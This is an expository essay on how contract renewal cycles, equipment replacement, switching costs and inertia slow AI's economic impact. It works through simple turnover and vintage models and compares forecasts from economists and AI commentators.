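# How contract renewal cycles and replacement inertia slow AI's economic impact

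## Contracts, equipment and customers as stocks that turn over

A new technology can be better than the old one when it goes on sale and still take years to have much effect on the economy. One reason is that firms and households hold contracts, machines and customer relationships from earlier years and reconsider each of them only occasionally. Economists have studied these delays since the late 1950s. Interest has revived with artificial intelligence because AI systems improve within months, while much of the work they could do is covered by commitments that last for years.

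Suppose a manufacturer signs a contract with an outsourcing company to process its invoices from January 2025 to December 2029. In autumn 2026, the finance director sees an AI product that does the same work with fewer errors at half the price. She can pay a termination fee and leave, ask the outsourcer for a discount, or buy the AI product and run it alongside the service she is already paying for. If she does none of these, the seller of the AI product earns nothing from this firm until 2030, however much the product improves.

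Banks hold cloud-computing contracts that they negotiated around storage, uptime and predictable use, before they had AI workloads, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Confront the Cloud Contracts Built for Yesterday*. Some clients, however, reopen IT-services contracts within two years of signing, according to analysts in HFS Research's *AI drives IT contract renegotiations within 24 months as pricing models shift* (2026), with the most pressure on deals worth more than $50 million a year. The evidence is thin because the executives and analysts named no contracts. It also concerns price more than choice of supplier, since the clients want their current supplier to commit to productivity improvements and share the gains.

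The *installed stock* is every contract, machine, system or customer relationship in force. The *flow* is the part of that stock that people sign, buy, renew or replace in a given period. If 100 manufacturers have five-year contracts with evenly spread signing dates, twenty contracts run out each year. The *turnover rate* (h), the share of the stock that comes up for a fresh decision in a year, is then 20 percent. If five of those twenty firms pick the AI product, the *switching share* (p) is 25 percent. The AI product gains only five of the 100 contracts that year, though it may be the better choice for all 100 firms.

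The switching share can be low even when the decision comes up. A *switching cost* is the money, effort and risk involved in leaving a current supplier or system. *Inertia* is a broader term for staying with a current arrangement, for any reason, when a better one is available. Sometimes people stay only because nobody looked for an alternative.

AI can spread in two ways without waiting for existing contracts and equipment to be replaced. An *overlay* is AI that a firm adds on top of an existing system or contract. For example, the finance director could have an AI tool start checking the outsourcer's work tomorrow. An *entrant* is a new firm that starts with AI and has no old stock to replace, but most of the customers it wants already buy from another firm. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2004) explains that switching costs hamper entrants who must win over rivals' customers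 in large numbers. The same costs can help an entrant who pursues only new customers, because an established firm that charges its captive buyers a high price leaves room to undercut it. How fast entrants can grow therefore depends partly on how many customers are choosing a supplier for the first time.

### What brings a decision up

A fixed-term contract expires on a date that both sides know in advance. A buyer who wants to leave earlier has to pay or persuade the supplier, and few firms want to spend staff time on a tender every year.

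Some of the best data on how often contracts are reset come from wages, and Taylor (2016) collects them in *The Staying Power of Staggered Wage and Price Setting Models in Macroeconomics*. Among about 10 million American workers under large union agreements, roughly 15 percent had a contract adjustment in a given quarter and 40 percent in a given year. In a survey of 17,000 European firms, about 60 percent changed wages once a year and 26 percent less often; 55 percent made the change in a particular month. The average gap between American union wage changes shrank as inflation rose, but it still exceeded a year in the inflationary 1970s. Wage deals differ from software contracts, since an employer usually resets terms with the same worker while a software buyer may not renew, but they are a case where strong pressure shortened the time between changes without eliminating it.

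Equipment has a service life but no expiry date. Its owner reconsiders it when it wears out, when it needs a large repair, or when a new machine is so much better that scrapping a working one saves money. This last condition is harder to meet than it looks because the owner has already paid for the old machine. Replacing it saves money only if its running cost is higher than the running cost plus the purchase price of the new one. For each unit of output, if the old machine costs $60 to run and a new one costs $40 to run and $30 to buy, keeping the old machine is $10 cheaper.

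David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow electrification of American factories before the 1920s largely to owners having serviceable plants that suited the older mechanical power and were unprofitable to replace. Firms that had begun to switch also did so slowly. Jovanovic and Yatsenko (2010), in *Investment in vintage capital*, cite Edwin Mansfield's data on American railroads, in which the median firm took 8 to 10 years to go from 10 percent to 90 percent diesel locomotives, with individual railroads ranging from 3 years to more than 14.

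Some customer relationships have no set end, such as those with a bank, a long-standing insurance broker or a family doctor, so nothing forces customers to decide whether to stay. They usually reconsider only when a fee, a house move or a bad experience gives them a reason to. Klemperer's examples of why they stay include the trouble of closing one bank account and opening another, the hours it takes to learn a new software package, and the points in an airline's frequent-flyer scheme. He also observes that sellers and buyers often run a long relationship on short contracts, which can make customers look more mobile than they are. If a household lets a one-year insurance policy renew by default for fifteen years, the nominal turnover rate is 100 percent a year, and all the delay comes from the low switching share.

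Organisations, too, can be slow to turn over. *AI's Effect on the US Economy Will Be Wildly Uneven*, a 2024 column in Advisor Perspectives, points out that significant parts of government, education, health care and the nonprofit sector go out of business very slowly or never. It predicts heavy pressure to adopt AI in fluid, competitive sectors and little elsewhere. If that is right, new entrants can have the least effect in sectors where existing organisations are least likely to close.

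### Turnover and the other causes of delay

Turnover is only one reason a useful technology spreads slowly, and people often blame it for delays that have other causes. To tell whether turnover is holding a firm back, one can ask whether the firm would buy the AI product tomorrow if every contract expired and every machine wore out tonight. If not, the delay has another cause.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers, who spend about 6 percent of their time checking the quality of ingredients. A camera system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system costs, so the bakery has reason not to buy it even with no contract in the way. Across the American economy, the article estimates that about 80 percent of visual tasks were technically feasible to automate, but only 23 percent, measured by pay, were worth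 automating after counting the cost of fitting the system to each user. That estimate is dated because it uses 2022 wages and the AI available then, but the mechanism still applies. If suppliers sold one system across a whole industry, they could spread the cost, and the share worth automating would rise to as much as 88 percent.

Learning and reorganisation also delay AI's economic impact. Nomura and Tatsumi (2026), in *AI Deployment and Productivity*, describe firms that already have the AI but must still connect it to old systems, redesign approvals and exception handling, and decide who watches the results. The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* ("GPT" here means general purpose technology), expects AI to take decades to have a large economic effect for this reason, as steam, electricity and personal computers did. Regulation is a third cause of delay. Narayanan, in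 *AI as Normal Technology*, includes safety requirements, laws and social norms among the limits on the speed of adoption. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects data-governance rules and the redesign of processes to hold back gains in health care, banking and insurance. An AI system may also be unable to do the job yet, or its supplier may lack the computing power to serve everyone who wants it.

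These delays can add up or overlap. The manufacturer has a little over three years left on its contract and might need two years to redesign its accounts department around the new product. If it finishes the redesign by the time the contract expires, the whole wait is a little over three years. If it starts only after the contract expires, the wait is more than five. Firms may not always manage the shorter wait, because it is awkward to rebuild a department around a product they have not yet bought.

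According to Fortune (2026), Goldman has used the computer era's reorganisation lag of 8 to 12 years as a guide to AI. Firms in that era were also waiting out contracts and running down old machines, so the figure presumably already includes some turnover delay. Adding a separate turnover delay would then count part of the wait twice. The causes of delay can also depend on each other. In Jovanovic and Yatsenko's model, a firm's spending on a new technology follows an S-shaped path only when both the firm learns to use the new equipment gradually and old and new equipment make each other more productive.

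### Where the idea comes from

Around 1960 Leif Johansen, W. E. G. Salter and Robert Solow built growth models in which new technology raises output only after someone buys the machine that contains it. A better jet engine, for example, does not raise productivity until airlines buy aircraft that use it. A machine's *vintage* is the technology of the year in which it was built. In the encyclopedia entry *Vintage Models*, van Zon explains that the average quality of the whole stock changes only gradually, as new machines replace those that wear out or are scrapped.

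In Johansen's version, a firm chooses freely among techniques before it installs a machine, but can't change that choice during the machine's life. Economists later called this "putty-clay", after clay that hardens in the kiln. Førsund and Vislie (2011), in *From Macro Growth to Disaggregated Production Studies*, report two results from the model that bear on AI. When machines last forever, the economy reaches the same long-run growth rate as one that can alter its machines at any time, but probably takes longer to get there. Slow technical progress favours long-lived machines, but with faster progress an economy can end up richer if its machines have shorter lives, because newer ones replace them.

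Vintage theorists also allowed for "disembodied" progress, such as a better way of organising production, which doesn't require new machines. AI doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its developers need new data centres but a customer can often use it on a computer they already own. According to Licandro's *Vintage Capital Growth Theory*, interest in vintage models collapsed in the late 1960s amid a dispute over how much embodiment mattered, and partly because the models were mathematically difficult. Interest revived in the 1990s, helped by new data.

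Macroeconomists developed a similar idea in the 1970s to explain why wages and prices adjust slowly. In John Taylor's simplest model, half of all firms set a price in each period and keep it for two periods. Each firm takes into account the prices that others have not yet changed, so the effects of a shock last longer than any single contract. Taylor called this the "contract multiplier", and he cites a later review by Peter Klenow and Benjamin Malin in which the real effects of monetary shocks last three to five times as long as individual prices. Something similar could happen with AI if buyers renew old systems because their suppliers and auditors still use them, but this is an analogy, and the estimates are about prices.

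The same literature distinguishes *time-dependent* resetting, in which firms act at scheduled times, from *state-dependent* resetting, in which they act when the gap between what they have and what they could have grows large enough. This distinction applies throughout the argument about AI. Taylor reports that about a third of European firms set prices mainly by the calendar, while two-thirds allow for some response to conditions.

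The economics of switching costs, which Klemperer and others developed from the 1980s, explains why a buyer may stay with a supplier even when the contract comes up for renewal. Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* says that lock-in hinders customers from changing suppliers when the suppliers' relative efficiency changes. Sellers can raise switching costs themselves, as Gillette did by repeatedly redesigning its razors so that rivals could not sell blades to fit them. Sellers also compete hard for buyers before lock-in begins, with introductory offers and price wars, and an AI supplier can do that as readily as an established firm.

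### Three positions

On one view, AI can spread only as contracts come up for renewal, machines need replacing and customers reconsider their suppliers, so its economic effect arrives at roughly the rate these stocks turn over, however capable the technology is.

A second view is that better AI shortens the wait, because a large enough gain leads firms to break contracts, scrap working machines or add overlays, or lets entrants take their customers. Andrew McAfee, whom Hanson quotes and disputes, expects generative AI to take effect faster than steam or electricity did, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language.

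The third view is that takeoff need not wait for the economy, because AI developers could use their own systems to make rapid progress while most firms are still under old contracts. The essay *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast progress, with the work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, and asks whether anyone can develop advanced AI inside the laboratory alone. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, and that this would be true even if AI systems improved themselves.

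The disagreement is about how fast the installed stock turns over, whether a larger gain speeds up turnover, and whether takeoff depends on it. The speed of turnover can be measured, and it differs widely between an office software licence and a locomotive. As for whether a larger gain speeds it up, the reopened IT contracts and the 1970s wage data both suggest that pressure shortens the wait, but they don't show by how much. Whether takeoff depends on turnover is a separate question, because someone can expect insurers to take twenty years to change and still expect AI capabilities to rise very quickly, if the research driving them does not need the insurers' money or data.

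## The case that turnover sets the pace

Several well-known writers expect AI's economic effects to arrive slowly, however fast the technology improves. Their main reasons are safety, regulation, the cost of computing and the difficulty of changing organisations, rather than contract cycles or the age of equipment. Turnover is a further cause of delay, and anyone with data on contract lengths and equipment ages can estimate it.

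### Who expects slow diffusion, and why

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They separate four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use the products, and changing organisations, laws and norms around them. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan identifies something that limits the speed of each stage. Invention slows when researchers crowd into the same methods. The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably holds up products. Adoption is slow because users have to learn and safety checks take time, and organisations and laws change last.

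They give safety the most weight where mistakes are costly, and they think diffusion there runs decades behind innovation. One of their examples, quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, is a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-records company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the popular evidence that people are adopting AI at record speed, because it counts users and ignores how much they use it. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that under 1 percent of ChatGPT users turned to its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after those models came out. These figures are more than a year old and a poor guide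 to use today, but the distinction between having a tool and relying on it still holds.

They do not expect capabilities to stall. When some readers took a disappointing model release in 2025 as support for their view, they replied that it was not, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeat in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will set the pace of transformation. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat the trials as something to redesign, so on their account part of the delay depends on policy.

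They come closest to arguing from turnover when they discuss air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the cost of keeping it has become obvious. But they blame institutions that are hard to reform, not the service life of the equipment.

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, predicts that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which he calls "very much a guess". New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) includes a description of his 2026 keynote with the same forecast, a rise from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent. He is optimistic about the technology but has doubts about everything that has to work alongside it.

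He argues that if AI produced ten times as many good drug ideas, the rate of drug approval would become the limit. In remarks to *The Economist*, which appear in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he says that the stronger the AI, the more you are held back by weaknesses in the other inputs, such as energy, regulation, data or sluggish institutions. He also uses the "O-ring" model of production, in which the worst performer sets the quality of the whole. Once AI does its part of a job very well, the people working with it will be the worst performers, and a better model will add little.

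He also points to cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take a rising share of spending. Much of the American economy already consists of government or government-subsidised sectors that he expects to adopt AI slowly or badly. The more AI raises productivity in other sectors, the larger these slow ones become as a share of the economy.

Analysts at the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) replied in February to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a Substack scenario in which AI rapidly destroys jobs. "Recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption," they wrote, meaning that AI does not spread itself just because it improves itself. They expect AI to follow an S-curve, with slow and expensive early adoption, then rapid growth, then saturation. They also argue that replacing white-collar workers would take vastly more computing power than firms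 use now, which would raise its price, and that firms would keep a worker wherever the computing for a task cost more than the worker.

That argument holds only if demand for computing grows faster than suppliers can expand capacity and cut costs. The analysts' data showed little change in the share of people using AI daily at work, but described early 2026 and could not rule out a later jump. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) notes that Cowen had recommended the piece and had made its point before, so the two are not quite independent sources.

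In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. They still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth. Turnover most directly affects the first, which is fast automation across the whole economy. The other four concern spending, investment, cyber incidents and the automation of research.

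Both sides appeal to history, and it does not settle the matter. Cowen notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, though he expects AI to be faster. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), those who expect rapid diffusion answer that a long lag is normal even for technologies that later transform the economy, and that people are adopting AI far faster than they adopted its predecessors.

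### The basic model

Suppose no unit of some large installed stock uses AI yet, where a unit is one contract, machine or customer relationship. With turnover rate h and switching share p, the share that has not converted, U, falls by hpU dt in a short interval dt. The solution is U = e^(−hpt), so the converted share after t years is

C(t) = 1 − e^(−hpt)

Setting C to one half gives the half-life of the old arrangement, ln 2/(hp), or about 0.69/(hp) years. Reaching 90 percent conversion takes ln 10/(hp), or about 2.3/(hp) years.

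If owners reconsider their machines every ten years on average and always choose the AI version (h = 0.10, p = 1), half the stock converts in 6.9 years and 90 percent in 23. Conversion slows over time because the same 10 percent a year applies to a shrinking remainder. If owners reconsider a third of the stock each year and choose AI half the time (h = 1/3, p = 0.5), the times are 4.2 and 13.8 years.

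The half-life depends only on the product of h and p. Among the 100 manufacturers with five-year invoicing contracts, h was 20 percent and p was 25 percent, so the product was 0.05 and the half-life was about fourteen years. Households that renew their insurance every year, with 5 percent switching each time, have the same half-life. Shorter contracts might help the manufacturers but would do little for the households, who already have a yearly chance to leave and rarely take it.

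The exponential curve assumes that a unit's chance of coming up this year does not depend on when it last came up. That is reasonable for a customer who reconsiders her bank when she happens to move house, but wrong for a fixed-term contract, which normally comes up only when it expires. If all contracts run for T years, their signing dates are evenly spread and every buyer picks AI, then 1/T of the original stock converts each year, and adoption rises in a straight line to 100 percent at year T.

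| Average time between decisions | Random timing: half converted | Random timing: 90% converted | Staggered fixed terms: half converted | Staggered fixed terms: 90% converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.1 years | 6.9 years | 1.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 5 years | 3.5 years | 11.5 years | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 years | 6.9 years | 23.0 years | 5.0 years | 9.0 years |
| 20 years | 13.9 years | 46.1 years | 10.0 years | 18.0 years |

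The table assumes that buyers choose AI at every decision. The two curves start at the same speed, so early data cannot distinguish them. With fixed terms, every buyer has converted by the end of one term, while with random timing some take much longer. If some buyers decline AI, full conversion takes longer than one term under fixed terms too. With five-year contracts and a 25 percent chance of choosing AI at each renewal (p = 0.25), the converted share is 25 percent after five years, 44 percent after ten and 58 percent after fifteen.

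Conversion is fastest on the first day in both curves, so neither is an S-curve. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) describes few formal models of how AI spreads. Most of those it cites are the kind used for epidemics or product launches, in which existing adopters lead others to adopt, so adoption starts slowly. If AI's spread also starts slowly, turnover cannot be the whole explanation. The most likely additional factor is a switching share that starts low and rises as products improve and buyers hear from one another.

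If h is again 0.10 but p climbs steadily from zero to one over ten years, 39 percent of the stock has converted by the end of that period, compared with 63 percent if every buyer had chosen AI from the beginning. Half the stock converts after 11.9 years instead of 6.9. The ten years buyers took to become convinced add only five years to the half-life, because some of the learning took place before their next decision was due anyway.

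### Why the stock is stickier than new contracts suggest

Newly signed contracts make turnover look faster than it is, because long contracts stay in force longer and so make up a larger share of existing contracts than of new ones. People who study a market often look at new contracts, so they can overestimate how quickly it turns over.

If buyers sign ten one-year contracts and ten nine-year contracts every year, the average new contract lasts five years. But on any given day, ten one-year contracts and ninety nine-year contracts are in force. The one-year contracts have half a year left on average and the nine-year contracts have four and a half, so the mean remaining term is 4.1 years. If all the new contracts ran for five years, it would be 2.5.

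The general formula comes from the same reasoning. A contract of length L spends L years in the stock, so its weight there is proportional to L, and on a random day it has on average L/2 left to run. If new contracts have mean length μ and variance σ², the mean remaining term is

(μ² + σ²)/(2μ)

With half the terms at one year and half at nine, μ is 5 and σ² is 16, so the formula gives an average wait of 41/10, or 4.1 years. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains the gap between the two halves of the table above. Random timing makes the standard deviation equal to the mean, so the average wait is μ, twice the wait with equal fixed terms.

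Both markets turn over 20 percent of their stock a year, so both convert 20 percent in the first year if every buyer chooses AI. By the end of that year, all the one-year contracts in the mixed market have converted, and only ten nine-year contracts expire in each later year. After five years, the uniform market has fully converted, while the mixed market has converted 60 percent. An analyst who extrapolated from the first year would correctly predict when the uniform market finishes converting, but the prediction for the mixed market would be four years too early.

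### Why averages mislead

Similarly, using the average turnover rate overstates conversion when different parts of the economy turn over at different speeds. Suppose half the stock has h = 0.5, roughly a two-year cycle, the other half has h = 0.05, a twenty-year cycle, and every decision goes to AI. After five years, 92 percent of the fast half and 22 percent of the slow half have converted, or 57 percent overall. Putting the average rate of 0.275 into the formula gives 75 percent.

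The error from using the average rate grows with time. After one year, 22 percent of the mixed stock has converted, while the average rate predicts 24 percent, a difference too small for most surveys to detect. But it takes 32 years for 90 percent to convert, while the average rate implies a little over eight. The error grows because the slow half makes up an increasing share of the remaining stock. After five years that share is nine-tenths, and the rate at which the remaining stock comes up for a decision has fallen from 27.5 percent a year to about 9.

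Real stocks seem to be mixed in this way. In Taylor's American union wage data, 15 percent of workers had a contract adjustment each quarter and 40 percent had one each year. If every worker had faced the same independent chance of an adjustment each quarter, the annual figure would have been about 48 percent. The shortfall suggests that some contracts reset often and others seldom.

Cowen's cost-disease argument suggests an even slower pace, because the slow sectors' share of spending would grow. The calculation above gives the two halves equal weight. If the slow half came to account for 60 percent of spending, the share converted after five years would drop from 57 to 50 percent. The slow sectors would hold back the total more just as the fast ones finished adopting.

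This may also be one reason forecasts differ so much. Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. Software firms adopt new tools quickly and have few old machines, so they resemble the fast half of the example. Someone who works at a software firm could describe it accurately and still be wrong about hospitals and railways.

### How much turnover alone would slow growth

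The conversion formula gives a rough growth rate for checking the forecasts above. Suppose AI doubles the output of every unit that adopts it, all units are the same size, and h = 0.10 with p = 1. After fifteen years, 78 percent of the stock has converted and output is 78 percent higher than it otherwise would be. That adds an average of about 3.9 percentage points a year to growth, with more than nine points in the first year and less in each later year. With ordinary growth of 2 percent, the economy would grow at roughly 6 percent a year on average.

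If a technology doubled output everywhere over a ten-year replacement cycle, growth would average about 7 percent a year. That is below 10 percent but above the 4 to 5 percent baseline that Moll and Imas favour, so the replacement cycle alone wouldn't hold growth down to their figure.

For Cowen's forecast the mismatch is much larger. Half a percentage point a year adds up to about 8 percent over fifteen years. If each conversion doubled output, only 8 percent of the stock could have converted by then, which implies a half-life of nearly 130 years. With a ten-year cycle, about 95 of every 100 buyers would have to reject AI each time they decided. Alternatively, every buyer could adopt AI and gain only about 10 percent. In both cases, the bottlenecks account for nearly all of the slowness in his forecast and turnover for very little. Anyone who thinks AI will soon double output wherever people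 use it cannot cite replacement cycles to support a forecast of 2.5 percent growth.

### The vintage gap

Units that have adopted a technology may also hold an old version of it. Suppose the quality of the best available machine, the frontier, grows at rate g, and each machine keeps the quality it had on the day its owner bought it. Let r be the average quality of the installed stock as a fraction of the frontier. Replacement lifts r by h(1 − r) a year, because a share h of the stock jumps to the frontier. The frontier's own movement lowers r by gr. The two balance when

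r = h/(h + g)

With h = 0.10, the installed stock averages 83 percent of frontier quality when progress is g = 0.02, 50 percent when g = 0.10, and 17 percent when g = 0.50. Faster progress leaves average quality further behind the frontier, even though it also improves faster. The lag in years shrinks, however, because old machines go out of date so quickly. Average quality matches that of the best machine from nine years earlier at g = 0.02, and from three and a half years earlier at g = 0.50.

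The formula counts only replacements. If some owners renew their old machine when the decision comes up, h becomes hp and the gap widens.

AI that a supplier runs on its own computers and sells over the internet can improve after the customer signs. The supplier swaps in a better model behind the same connection, so a customer who signed in 2025 can be using a 2026 model without a new contract. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new AI capabilities now reach users instantly, whereas people who took up the internet in the 1990s had to wait for cheaper computers and faster lines. Turnover still delays when a firm becomes a customer, but after that the firm gets better models as the supplier adopts them. AI built into a vehicle or a scanner is more likely to stay as it was when bought, unless the maker can update it remotely.

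Many firms will probably get only part of this benefit. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, by Tewari (2026) of the venture capital firm Omega Venture Partners, models a firm whose AI system captures a share ρ of later improvements at the frontier. ρ is low when the firm has built its data pipelines, checks and staff procedures around one model's behaviour, so that moving to a better model means paying to redo much of that work. If quality was 1 at installation and the frontier has since reached 5, the firm's system has a quality of 2 if ρ = 0.25 and 5 if ρ = 1.

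With this share included, the vintage formula gives an average installed quality of ρ + (1 − ρ)h/(h + g). When h = 0.10 and g = 0.50, the average is 17 percent of the frontier without updating, 38 percent with ρ = 0.25, and 92 percent with ρ = 0.9. Networked AI therefore avoids the vintage gap to the extent that customers can use the new model, which depends as much on their own systems as on the supplier's.

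A low ρ can also lead firms to delay buying. Say an AI system costs $12 million to install and would save $10 million this year, and next year's version would save $20 million. If a system bought now captures a fifth of the improvement (ρ = 0.2), it will save $12 million next year, for a net gain of $10 million over the two years. Waiting and buying next year's version gains $8 million, so the firm should buy now. But if next year's version would save $40 million, buying now gains $14 million and waiting gains $28 million, so the firm should wait. With ρ = 1, buying now would gain $38 million, and the firm should again buy now.

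Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox". In the turnover model, a firm whose contract expires while AI is improving quickly may renew the old service for another term, which lowers p just when AI looks most impressive. He finds that a limited pilot can beat both buying and waiting if the firm learns enough from it to justify the cost. Many surveys would count a firm running a pilot as an AI user even though its main contract had not moved. But his model leaves out competition, and a firm that expected rivals to take its customers while it waited would have less reason to wait.

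### What the formulas assume

All these results hold the turnover rate fixed, however good AI becomes. They assume that nobody breaks a contract or scraps a working machine early, nobody adds AI on top of an existing system, and no entrant takes customers from firms with old systems. They also treat each decision as independent of the last, so a buyer who has declined AI three times is as likely to accept it the fourth time as a buyer considering it for the first time.

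Conversion is slower without the last assumption, since the buyers left at the end are probably the most reluctant. The turnover rate could also fall, for instance if suppliers who see AI coming offer discounts for longer contracts.

Most of the other assumptions bias the results towards delay, and small departures from them matter. If owners of 5 percent of the remaining units left early each year to buy AI, the half-life at h = 0.10 would drop from 6.9 years to 4.6. Overlays fit the model least well, because a firm that adds AI to an existing service starts using it without any change in h or p.

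## The case that better AI shortens the wait

People who expect AI to spread quickly can accept the turnover model's arithmetic and still reject its forecasts. They argue that h and p depend on choices. Every year, someone decides whether to leave a contract or a machine alone for another year, and when a contract runs out, someone decides what to do next. If AI offers these people more, they should reconsider sooner, which raises h, and choose AI more often, which raises p.

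Raising the switching share, p, can shorten the wait only so far. For the 100 manufacturers with five-year contracts, raising p from 25 to 75 percent would cut the half-life from about fourteen years to 4.6 without anyone breaking a contract. If every buyer chose AI, the half-life would be 3.5 years, and better AI could not shorten it further by raising p. For adoption to go faster, firms would have to leave contracts early or get AI without changing them. If every buyer chose AI and 20 percent of the remaining firms also left early each year, the half-life would drop to 1.7 years.

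### When to scrap something that still works

Under the classic scrapping rule, an owner replaces a working machine once its running cost exceeds the full cost of buying and running a new one. In the earlier example, the old machine cost $60 a unit to run and a new one had a full cost of $70, so keeping the old one was cheaper. If AI cut the new machine's running cost by $15 a unit, its full cost would fall to $55 and the owner should scrap the old one, even if it had twenty good years left. Engineers call the old machine the "defender" and the new one the "challenger", and Penn State's *General Replacement Philosophy* teaches that the choice between them should be based on economics, not physical wear.

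Competition puts pressure on owners who would rather not do the sum. Myers and Nakamura (1980), in *Energy and Pollution Effects on Productivity*, modelled an industry in which the full cost of the newest plant sets the price of the product. An older plant closes when that price no longer covers its running cost, which in their simplest case is its wage bill. If the price falls at a steady rate a, and wages take up a share s of a plant's revenue on the day it opens, the plant's life in years is

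n = ln(1/s)/a

With wages at 60 percent of opening revenue (s) and progress at 2 percent a year (a), a plant lasts about 25 years. If progress speeds up to 10 percent a year with s unchanged, the formula gives only five years. But nobody would build a plant with five years to earn back its cost unless the margin were larger at the start. If building it still costs the same number of years' wages, and interest is ignored, the opening margin has to grow until wages are about 36 percent of revenue, and the plant then lasts about ten years. In this model, progress five times as fast therefore raises the turnover rate (h) only about two and a half times, from roughly 4 percent a year to roughly 10 percent.

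The effect of better AI on replacement also depends on whether the improvement requires new equipment. *Technological progress, obsolescence and depreciation* (Boucekkine, del Río and Martinez, 2006) presents a related model in which faster progress built into new equipment shortens the life of equipment and raises the scrapping rate. Faster disembodied progress, which does not require new machines, does the opposite. AI comes in both forms. A factory robot that only works with this year's chips makes last year's robot less worth keeping, while a software agent that can operate a twenty-year-old accounting system gives the owner a reason to keep it.

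Sellers may not want to hurry either. *Capital growth since the 19th century* (2026) argues that buyers as a group pay for new technology out of the depreciation on the old. A seller who makes customers' equipment obsolete too early destroys some of the money that would have paid for the replacement, and so earns more by phasing in the new technology as the old wears out. This could describe a company that dominates its market and sells both generations. It is less convincing for a start-up, which keeps all the revenue from each sale and bears almost none of the loss it causes. The argument also assumes that the money comes from equipment budgets, and for much of AI the obvious source is payroll.

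### Paying for both

Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for customer-service software under a contract it cannot cancel for two years. An AI product that does the same job costs $400,000 a year.

If the AI only replaces the software, the company should wait, because switching now means paying $1.4 million a year instead of $1 million, which wastes $0.8 million over the two years. If the AI also does work that costs the company $2 million a year in wages, the company should switch now. It would still pay for both products, but it would save $2 million a year in wages for an extra $0.4 million, leaving it $1.6 million a year better off than if it had waited.

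The company owes the $1 million either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Until the contract ends, adopting the AI is worthwhile only if it earns more than its price by doing something the old product doesn't. If it does, a company with ten years left on its contract gains as much each year as one with two. If it doesn't, the company has no financial reason to switch until the contract ends or the supplier agrees to a cheap exit. In the software-only case, the company should leave if the exit fee is less than 60 percent of what it still owes.

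The old supplier can respond to a product that only replaces its software by offering to match the $0.4 million at renewal. But it would lose the customer to the labour-saving product even if it gave its software away, because staying would mean giving up $2 million in savings to avoid a $0.4 million bill.

The example favors AI by assuming that the wage savings appear at once. If they took a year, the company would be $0.4 million down after the first year and $1.2 million up after the second. The first-year loss is awkward for a manager with an annual budget, but it's a weak reason to wait, because the same slow year would follow a later start. Waiting makes more sense if next year's version will be much easier to install, which is Tewari's paradox again. A more ordinary obstacle is that the person who approves the software purchase may run a different department from the one that saves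 on wages, and may get no credit for the saving.

Much therefore depends on how often AI takes over paid work, as in the $2 million example. A cheaper version of an existing product has to wait for the renewal date, while a product that takes over paid work does not. The more work AI can do reliably, the more buyers will have reason to switch before their contracts end. Contracts could look like a firm barrier for years and then stop mattering to many buyers within a short time.

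### Overlays, entrants and agents

An overlay passes the same test more easily because the old system keeps running, so nobody has to move the data or retrain everyone. Suppose the company with the software contract can buy an AI assistant that works inside the old software, costs $0.2 million a year and saves $1.2 million in wages. The company should buy it right away, since it can do so without ending its contract.

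Once a company has added an overlay, it has less reason to replace the old software. When the contract expires, full replacement is worth $2.6 million a year to a company without the overlay (the $1 million fee and $2 million in wages it saves, less the new system's $0.4 million price). It is worth $1.6 million a year to a company with the overlay. If switching costs a one-time $5 million, the overlay lengthens the payback time from about two years to about three. Overlays can therefore bring early gains forward and delay later ones. How much that matters depends on how much of the total gain an overlay can capture. Myers and Nakamura found that manufacturing plants can change while they are running, but that the largest changes in production methods come when new plants replace old ones.

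New entrants have no existing stock to replace. Under the scrapping rule, they most threaten established firms whose costs are mainly running costs. An established railway has already paid for its track, so it can keep undercutting a newcomer until the newcomer's full cost falls below the railway's running cost. A brokerage or an accounting firm has already paid for little of what it needs. If $90 of every $100 it spends is wages and rent that it must pay again next month, an AI-based rival with a full cost of $50 can charge less than the old firm needs to stay open. The old firm then depends on its customers' reluctance to switch.

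Even a successful entrant needs time to grow. New firms that together hold 1 percent of a market and double their share every year pass half the market in the sixth year. That is much faster than the fourteen-year half-life of the manufacturers' contracts, and this growth pattern fits the slow start of an S-curve better than the turnover formula does. But the new firms must keep doubling their share as they move from adventurous customers to cautious ones.

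The third route is an AI agent that finds the customer a better supplier and does the paperwork. It affects p by doing the yearly comparison of insurance policies that most households skip. It also lowers the part of the switching cost that consists of forms and phone calls.

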